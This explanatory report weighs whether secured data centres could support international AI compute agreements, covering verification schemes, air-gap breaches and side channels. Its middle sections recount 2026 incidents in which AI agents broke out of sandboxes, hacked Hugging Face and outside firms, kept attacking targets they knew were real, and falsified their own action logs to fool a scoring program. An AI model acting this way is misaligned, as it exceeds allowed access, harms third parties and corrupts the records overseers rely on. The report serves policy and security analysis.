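# Secure data centres as a basis for international agreements on AI compute

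## What a compute agreement would ask of security

A compute agreement is a treaty or looser arrangement between states that limits what its members do with large stocks of AI chips. "Compute" means processing capacity, mainly the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. No compute agreement exists, but researchers have been working out since about 2023 what one would need. Many of their designs rely on secured data centres, where nobody can steal a model or smuggle one out, but an inspector can still establish what the machines are doing.

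All of these designs involve an operator, the state or company that runs the monitored data centre, and a verifier, the party that checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. The verifier could be a rival government or an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would probably fill both roles.

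### Why chips

An agreement could in principle limit any input to AI, such as data, algorithms or electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for choosing compute. Developers cannot do without it, and the amount used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It takes up space in large buildings, so others can find it. A state can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that electricity has too many other uses for anyone to account for it all, and that stored data and algorithms fit into spaces too small to search for.

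Baker and colleagues' scheme works like an audit. Operators declare their large clusters and what they use them for. The verifier then checks that the declared uses are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared chips or data centres. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months under one party's control, even if the chips are in many places. The scheme exempts home computers and small clusters, partly because checking them would be intrusive and partly because small violations can't be distinguished from measurement error. Baker and colleagues admit that this leaves a gap, since a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Better chips and algorithms also make any fixed capability cheaper to reach each year. They therefore doubt that an agreement could block a given capability forever, and see verification as a way to watch the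 newest models while defences catch up.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over industrial inputs. But compute comes first on NIPP's own list of those inputs, and chips can be counted. The harder problem is that counting a country's chips, unlike counting its warheads, reveals very little of what matters, because the same chip can train a forbidden model one month and forecast the weather the next. The verifier therefore has to find out what the chips are being used for inside a data centre that holds many secrets.

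### Training a model and running one

An AI model is made up of learned numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, software feeds the model huge quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to answer a question or carry out a task without changing them.

The two activities differ enormously in scale. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running at two operations per weight for every token the model handles. Take an invented model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

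6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take ten million seconds, or just under four months, to complete the training run, which makes it hard to hide. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. They fit on one ordinary solid-state drive, so they are easy to carry away, and a few dozen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can run them.

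Some proposals build on this difference. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a plan that he and more than two dozen other researchers published in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which lack operations needed for efficient training. Designers could also restrict those chips to approved models. Stopping production would not by itself address the training-capable chips already in place.

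Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies build models, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training software strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing in such a run can go into the attempts, which are inference. A verifier who sees chips generating text therefore cannot rule out training.

### Three example rules

A first example is a cap on training size, say 10²⁶ operations for any one model. The verifier has to add up the computing in declared data centres and make sure that no large undeclared ones exist. But an operator could train a model part of the way in one data centre, then move the weights to another and continue there, so that each site shows a run below the cap. The verifier therefore needs some control over what leaves each site. It also has to be quick. Breakout time is the time a party would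 need, after starting to cheat, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. For the invented model above, it is just under four months. If the cheater can get weights that someone else has already trained past the cap, breakout time falls to the time needed to install them.

A cap can also fail in its purpose even when everyone obeys it, as Baker and colleagues point out, because the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. That is one argument for a list of permitted models. Operators would test each model for dangerous abilities and could run at scale only the models that pass. The verifier must then be able to recognise a model without holding a copy of it. It can do this with a commitment, a short fingerprint (or hash) computed from the weights that fixes their content without revealing it. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, which matters because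 a little further training can strip the safeguards out of an approved model. However, the fingerprint cannot prove that the model on file is the one running on the chips when inspectors are absent.

The third rule demands the most from security. It lets a state keep a dangerous model, perhaps for research, on condition that the model stays inside secured sites. A cap on training can still work if a state cheats slightly, but a single copy taken out on a drive permanently breaks containment for that model. Baker and colleagues think that only two kinds of mechanism might verify containment. One is security built into the chips, such as encryption that only other chips with the same protection can undo. The other is the network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. They do not expect whistleblowers or power meters to be reliable here, since a small deployment needs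 few accomplices and its power use falls within the meters' margin of error.

### What "secure" has to mean

People who call a data centre secure usually mean that thieves and saboteurs cannot get in. Guards, locks and access lists provide this protection. Many sensitive sites add an air gap, so their systems have no connection to outside networks.

Containment means keeping models and results inside the site. Results are harder to contain because they can be much smaller. A stolen model is two terabytes, but a capable model might find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system, and a description of that flaw fits on one page. Information can also leave through a side channel, an unintended path such as timing, radio emission or power draw. Isolation means preventing unauthorised information, people or devices from crossing the site's boundary in either direction, and it serves both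 protection and containment.

Security must also keep the operator's information confidential from the verifier, who should learn only whether the operator complies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" and expects resistance from states that see inspection as a threat to their own systems. One remedy is to have a program run the inspection. Both sides read the program in advance, the operator supplies the model, the verifier supplies the tests, and the program outputs only the verdict. A bare "pass" or "fail" carries very little information, so little can be stolen through it. The tests must also be kept secret from the operator, who could otherwise prepare a model to pass them.

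Such a program might run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The UN board judges that current versions, which chip makers sell as Confidential Computing, are unlikely to be secure against every state, and it is disputed whether any existing form of security is strong enough for a treaty to rely on. The alternative is to run the program in a building that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and processing the data it collects in one "mutually verified" data centre. They think a serious effort could make this work within a few years.

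A breach is a failure of isolation, whoever causes it, while a violation occurs when an operator breaks the agreement's rules. Either can happen without the other. If a burglar steals weights from an honest operator, that is a breach, but the operator has committed a violation only if the agreement also requires it to keep the model inside the data centre. An operator that trains a model larger than the agreement allows commits a violation even if the isolation is intact.

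### Four adversaries

The operator's own state has the greatest advantages. It controls the building, the staff and the police, and it can spend months alone with any monitoring device that the verifier leaves behind. But its wish to keep looking compliant restrains it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Tamper-evident equipment, on which interference leaves detectable traces, may be enough against such an adversary, and it is much easier to build than tamper-proof equipment, which prevents interference altogether.

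The verifier's state may use inspection as cover for espionage, either to steal weights or algorithms or to identify targets to bomb. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of attack. Theft may be the more serious worry for AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and offers this opinion as a reason for Congress to act. If he is right, an American operator would be admitting inspectors from a state that is already stealing from it.

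Third parties include criminals, terrorists and every government outside the agreement. They have no good standing under the treaty to lose, so the threat of detection deters them less, and a device that only records a break-in is little use once they have stolen the weights. They can also make the operator look guilty of something it did not do.

The fourth adversary is the AI system itself. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations' sites. The companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. A security plan designed around intruders can overlook the model because it doesn't need to break in. It already runs on the chips, often with access that its operator granted so that it could do useful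 work.

### One site, four tests

Suppose that country A keeps a dangerous model in a data centre with 30,000 chips. The site has an air gap, metal shielding against radio emissions, and armed guards who search everyone at the gate. These measures protect the model very well from foreign hackers and criminals, but they do almost nothing to stop A's own government from taking it elsewhere, because the guards work for A. If a minister wants a copy of the weights at a second, undeclared site, an officer can carry out a drive without being searched. The same walls would also hide an oversized training run from country B, the verifier, which could learn little from the power lines outside except that the chips are busy.

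So A lets B install network taps, which copy the traffic between the chips and send it to B for analysis. B can now catch a lot of cheating, but it may also be collecting the model's weights, which pass along those cables whenever the operator loads the model or spreads it across machines. Confidentiality has therefore failed. Protection is also worse than before, because the line that carries data out to B breaks the air gap, giving hackers a way in and the model a way out.

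The two countries might then agree that the taps record only fingerprints and that only a few bytes reporting the verdict leave the site each day. This would repair much of the damage if A has not tampered with the taps and B has not hidden anything in them. Whether a data centre is secure depends on which job its security is meant to do and against whom.

### Where the talks stand

Governments have agreed on far less than any of this. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

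Five days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words but kept the term AI (both texts are in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not define "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", an objection that would presumably apply to an inspection regime for data centres.

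The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to the Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would be of some use for a future list of permitted models.

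Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he defended American limits on chip sales to China. The Commerce Department had tightened those limits three days before the summit, including for chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Secured data centres would be little help with that, because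 a verifier can't tell from inspecting chips whether an officer approved a strike.

The newest official step is a domestic one in the United States, where the White House and six companies set dates on 3 December for carrying out their voluntary safety accord, including a promise to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further than officials have, using lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. But as of early December neither government had published terms for verifying a limit on compute, and there was no agreed threshold, list of sites to declare or right of inspection. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

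## How isolated facilities have been breached

Nobody has yet built a data centre for a compute agreement, so the evidence on how well isolation holds comes from other settings. The oldest concerns air-gapped government and industrial networks. University researchers have since shown what can leak from a computer with no connections, and employees have carried secrets out of companies and intelligence agencies. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be cut off from it.

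### Malware carried in by hand

An air gap blocks attacks over a network, but people still bring software in and take results out, often on removable drives, and attackers use the same drives. The most famous case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Ray Kelly, a software security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine, it was self-spreading malware that entered the plant on a USB drive. By outside estimates, it ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Meanwhile, it sent normal readings to the operators' screens, so an inspector who relied on the plant's own instruments would have seen nothing wrong.

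ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed 15 years of malware built for air-gapped networks. It counted only toolkits, meaning sets of programs that together open a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and an outside attacker. SecurityWeek reports that ESET found 17, all of which used USB drives and attacked Windows computers, and that four had come to light in a single year. The same toolkit can be used against more than one network, so the number of networks breached could be much higher. ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity (2021), attributes all 17 to "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded groups that often work for a state.

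The ProjectSauron malware toolkit went undetected for five years. It used USB drives that looked like approved devices but had several hundred megabytes of hidden space for stolen data, according to an account quoted in *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016). That is plenty for documents and passwords but very little for a frontier model. Stealing the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take 4,000 trips at 500 megabytes each, or one trip for someone who could openly carry a large drive through the gate.

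The thefts continued after ESET's survey. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again using USB drives. According to CPO Magazine, investigators still don't know for certain how the group first got in.

None of the 17 toolkits would work against a data centre that ran Linux and had no usable USB ports. But a working AI data centre constantly takes in new code, training data and replacement parts, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says in a company press release that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or careless staff. Both problems are likely at a site that is hard to update and tedious to work in.

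### Leaks through heat, sound and radio

Computers also give off heat, noise, light and radio waves, and software can vary these to send a signal. Much of the research comes from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where a group has built dozens of such side channels. Most work over between half a metre and ten metres. At the slow end, two computers 40 centimetres apart exchanged eight bits an hour through changes in temperature. In a 2024 demonstration called RAMBO, radio emissions from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits a second over a few metres. A few optical channels are several times faster.

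Nearly all of these techniques require the attacker to first get software onto the isolated machine to make it transmit, and to have a receiver close by, such as an infected phone in somebody's pocket. An older kind of eavesdropping only picks up what a machine emits anyway. It can reconstruct the picture on a screen, but the attacker can't use it to make the machine transmit a particular file.

At 1,000 bits a second, the two-terabyte model would take:

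(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 507 years.

Compressing each weight from sixteen bits to four would cut the transfer time to 127 years, usually with some loss of quality. Sending the uncompressed weights in a month would require about six million bits a second, roughly 6,000 times the rate in the demonstration. Infecting 10,000 machines and giving each its own receiver could send them in 18 or 19 days if the signals did not interfere, but a thief who could place that many receivers inside the building would surely have an easier way to steal the weights.

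Smaller secrets can be leaked much faster. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24 seconds at the same rate, so a description of a software flaw could get out within minutes. A 256-bit encryption key takes a quarter of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup stored elsewhere, would need only the key to decrypt them.

In 2021, WeLiveSecurity reported that no publicly disclosed attack was known to have used any of the laboratory techniques. Attackers may have preferred USB drives because they were much easier to use. Somebody may also have used the techniques successfully without being detected, since a signal that lasts a few seconds leaves little for an investigator to find.

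AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a command line, have also used a side channel. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI asked agents to attack its own defences, and that some of them passed messages between two isolated environments through shared hardware. One agent's activity slowed the hardware down, and the other read the message from the changes in response time. In most of the communication tests, the researchers had suggested possible channels or supplied a method, so the tests are weak evidence of whether agents would find such a channel unaided. They do show that an air gap around the whole building would not stop two models inside it from communicating. Researchers have used related leaks to attack the protected areas of chips.

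### Insiders and theft

An air gap does not keep out staff who have passes, passwords and reasons to be inside. Edward Snowden was a contractor at the US National Security Agency, which takes isolation as seriously as almost any organisation. In 2013 he left the country with thousands of classified documents from networks that had no connection to the public internet.

AI companies have also had security breaches. The US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The copying began in May 2022, but Google did not discover it until December 2023. Model weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly and Meta could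 not get them back.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, and the report was for a long time the standard reference on protecting weights. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind an operation, then defined five matching security levels. A site at level 3, for example, can probably stop most attackers in category 3.

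| Level | Attackers a site at this level should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A competent professional looking for easy targets | Weeks of work, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
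| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

A rule that keeps a dangerous model inside secured sites would need level five on RAND's security scale, because every capable state outside the agreement would treat the model as a top-priority target. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach that level without years of further work and help from government. RAND also assumes that a site's owner wants to keep the model's weights inside, so its scale has no level for a site whose owner is the suspect, as an operator would be under a treaty.

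AI companies seem to have remained well short of level five. Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" security standard, introduced in May 2025, was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, which puts it short of level four on RAND's scale. Then, in late March 2026, Anthropic leaked material twice in one week with no attacker involved. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) recounts how a wrongly configured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine update included the full source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither leak involved model weights, which a company would presumably guard more closely than its web pages. Still, a data centre under a treaty would have to avoid mistakes like these for years, with thousands of staff and contractors.

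### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 were new in that the model itself crossed the boundary. To measure how well a new model can hack, a company has agents attack practice targets in a sandbox, an environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's own systems. The company also switches off some of the model's safeguards so that the test measures its full ability.

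OpenAI's sandbox had no open connection to the internet, but agents could fetch the software they needed through an internal server that was connected. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on this server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

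The server crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they knew of and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an account of missed warnings. That seems fair, though hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating with one another.

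Once outside, the agents collected login credentials that people had left exposed in public places. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the platform, where developers share models and data. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

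Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

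The investigators also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, at least one entry showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and aimed at the scoring program, not human readers. But many ideas for verification rely on logs made inside the operator's data centre, and here the software under observation was able to alter its log. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' account, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text.

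RAND's table looks dated after this incident, because it rates attackers by people, time and money on the assumption that skilled labour is scarce. Seven hundred agents compromised a well-known technology company over a long weekend without being asked to. They were less effective than seven hundred trained intelligence officers would have been, and many of them duplicated one another's work or got in the way.

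OpenAI learned what had happened largely from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents with more than 17,000 recorded events, and says that the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents' activity inside its own research systems. Staff did not connect this activity to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face's later analysis, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), puts the start of the hacking on 9 July, two days earlier than OpenAI does.

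### Test environments left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. The tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to evaluate their models. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines with live internet access, although the model had been told they had none.

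The hacking in these incidents was basic, and no agent had to defeat a barrier. In four of the six runs, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package on a public registry, where the package stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. However, in the four runs against the first company, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack.

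Other developers had used the same supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In Google's test, in May, Gemini got into three companies. It guessed a password at one and got into the other two with login details it had found in public online records, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. One supplier's error therefore affected four of the largest AI developers, none of which seems to have checked independently that the environment was closed. States that relied on one shared design for secure data centres would run the same risk on a larger scale.

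Some other widely reported incidents were not breaches of isolation. For example, OpenAI has described unsanctioned actions by one of its models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the agents in those tests had open internet access by design.

### The breach of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. The next agent to get out was in a training run, not a hacking test, and its task was to identify a person from biographical details and hints in a post. When its search tool found nothing, ynet reports, the agent found a badly configured part of the system that translates website names into network addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France to check the connection.

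Monitoring software raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then did not work as expected. Staff were unsure whether they should stop the run, and the agent continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most advanced models for 11 days. Accounts differ on how well OpenAI understands what happened. iXBT's *После скандалов OpenAI попыталась запереть ИИ в оффлайн-среде без интернета* (2026) reports that investigators found and fixed several weaknesses but could not establish exactly how the agent got around the restrictions.

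When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it gave the models a stored copy of part of the web to practise on instead of the live internet, but it could not cut every connection. It had already reduced the connections to those needed for jobs such as measurement, logging and authentication, and had then set agents to attack the remaining services. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one", according to the company's statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws and tightened the restrictions.

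Isolated facilities have been breached through their connections to the outside. This is a problem for a compute agreement, because a verifier's data line out of the building would add another such connection. Inspectors could carry the results out by hand instead, but attackers have also used USB drives to get into isolated facilities.

### How long breaches went unnoticed

| Breach | Time to discovery | How it came to light |
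|---|---|---|
| ProjectSauron | Five years | Outside security researchers found it |
| Claude in Irregular's environments | About three months for the earliest run | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
| Gemini in Irregular's environments | Two to three months | Irregular told Google |
| OpenAI's agents online from 8 July | 11 days to an alert, 12 to the link with Hugging Face | An alert about other activity, then contact with the victim |
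| OpenAI's agent of 20 September | About 15 minutes | Automatic monitoring |

The table does not show how long the people affected waited to be told. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its case at the end of July but did not think it had to tell the public, who heard in September. OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing, according to iXBT, including a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company's response had been inadequate.

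Delays of this length matter because the breakout time for the invented model in the earlier example is just under four months. A verifier who took three months to notice the forbidden training run would have a few weeks left to act, and one who took 84 days would have about a month. With stolen weights, even a 15-minute delay like the one on 20 September could be too long. The failure that day came after the alert, when a machine did not stop what it should have and people hesitated. An international inspectorate would probably hesitate longer, since it would have to consult governments.

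Spot checks can easily miss rare events. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read nearly 40% for a 95% chance. Anthropic could check every transcript because it owned them and had automated tools to search them, but a verifier might have neither.

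The real delays may be even longer, because the record contains only breaches that somebody discovered. Stuxnet came to light after it had spread to computers far from Natanz, and it might have stayed secret for many more years if it had not left the plant. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and would probably never have known if OpenAI's accident had not prompted a search. Intelligence agencies have no reason to publicise a successful theft, and Google's silence until September suggests that companies do not always report an embarrassing breach.

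The record is also biased in the other direction, because most of the places in it were much easier to get into or out of than a purpose-built treaty site would be. OpenAI's sandbox had a working route to the internet for software downloads, and Irregular's machines were online. Outside researchers already had the LLaMA weights. A facility built to RAND's fifth level would have none of these openings, so agents might fail there where they succeeded in July. The main exception is the NSA, whose documents were taken by a man with authorised access.

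The known breaches don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many air-gapped networks exist or how many have never been breached. Nuclear weapons laboratories and signals intelligence agencies have the most experience of strict isolation, and they seldom publish their breaches.

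## Whether existing security can carry an agreement

The breaches described above support an argument that states should not rest a compute agreement on today's security at all. It has five premises:

1. Ordinary security protects a data centre's owner, but under a treaty the owner may be the cheat.
2. A breach can stay secret.
3. Nobody can take back copied weights.
4. The states with the strongest attackers are the ones that would sign.
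5. Many sites use the same chips and software, so one flaw can open all of them.

If all five are true, a state could rely for years on a barrier that had already failed, and find out only when it was too late to act.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about the owner is the hardest to answer. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. They leave unclear, for example, whether weights or the saved copies of a half-trained model count as critical data. A committee could close those gaps, but the owner would still employ the guards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of checking an agreement into three groups, and data centre inspections fall into the one group that requires the approval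 of the state under suspicion. Everyone can see a refusal, however, so an owner who wants to cheat without arousing suspicion has to keep letting the inspectors in and fool them every time.

Whether a breach stays secret depends partly on what the cheating state does next. A state that steals model weights and runs a few copies in a basement leaves almost no trace. A training run that exceeds an agreed cap is much harder to hide, because it takes months, during which satellite images, power records or leaks from engineers could reveal it.

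Once weights have been copied, the copy cannot be taken back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a much-debated paper on AI and national security, compares publicly releasing a dangerous model to publishing a recipe for a bioweapon. It argues that public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use such a weapon. How much a thief gains also depends on chips. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over sabotaging rival AI projects, notes that China's shortage of chips might keep it behind the United States even if it had the same models. A chip shortage therefore offers some protection in an economic or military race, but none if the danger is instructions that one copy of the model can write in an afternoon.

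The parties to an agreement would certainly include the strongest attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it implausible that AI companies could keep a superpower out. Trying could take years of extreme effort. The companies would have to lose many of their best people, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and move the remaining staff somewhere isolated. They therefore recommend only enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders acting for a cause.

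*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components from China, which gives attackers a lasting way in through the supply chain. Under a treaty between the United States and China, an American operator's data centre could contain parts from the verifier's own country. Even if several sites share a flaw because they use the same equipment, an attacker still has to reach each isolated site, and each new use of the flaw adds to the risk that somebody finds it, as happened with Stuxnet.

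The premises are mostly true, with qualifications that matter more for some rules than for others. The replies concern whether security has to stay this weak and whether an agreement needs strong security.

### Rebuilding the machines

Much of the software that attackers exploit has nothing to do with AI. An office computer needs software to open many kinds of attachments, work with many kinds of printers and run programs from the 1990s. An AI chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers and passes the results to neighbouring chips, so it could need much less software between it and the network. A determined owner could rewrite that software from scratch and then formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification.

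Formal verification used to be very slow. The best-known example, an operating-system core called seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, yet its proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI models that write code and proofs are reducing the work required. Operators already replace their chips every few years, so they could introduce a clean design with the next generation.

A new site can also leave out most of the features that make old ones easy to attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which is RAND's fifth security level. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks such sites can be built today with proven technology, although it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps. The sites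 would be inconvenient because the software stays fixed, there are few connections and hardly anyone may go in. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and not for general use.

This contradicts *Superintelligence Strategy* less than it seems to. RAND's sites only run finished models, so the hundreds of researchers whom *Superintelligence Strategy* describes as a risk would not work there. But a model first spends months at a training site, where people change the code every day, and that site is a better target for a thief.

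The chip is also a problem, because a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as designed. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay explaining a proposed inspection system, describes how researchers showed they could sabotage a chip just by altering the concentration of impurities in its silicon. They added no circuitry, and standard optical inspection would not have detected the change. There is no accepted method for proving that a piece of electronics has no hidden functions.

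Even perfect hardware and software would not change the first premise, because a fully verified computer still carries out its owner's instructions, including an instruction to copy the weights. Rebuilding the machines is a good defence against foreign hackers, and perhaps against the model itself, but a verifier would still need another way to constrain the operator.

A 2025 essay in War on the Rocks pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to start with existing data centres.

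### What an imperfect barrier can do

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working paper on verification, argues that security does not have to make every leak impossible, because a state that signs an agreement presumably wants something from it, such as its rival's restraint, and loses that if the rival catches it cheating and withdraws.

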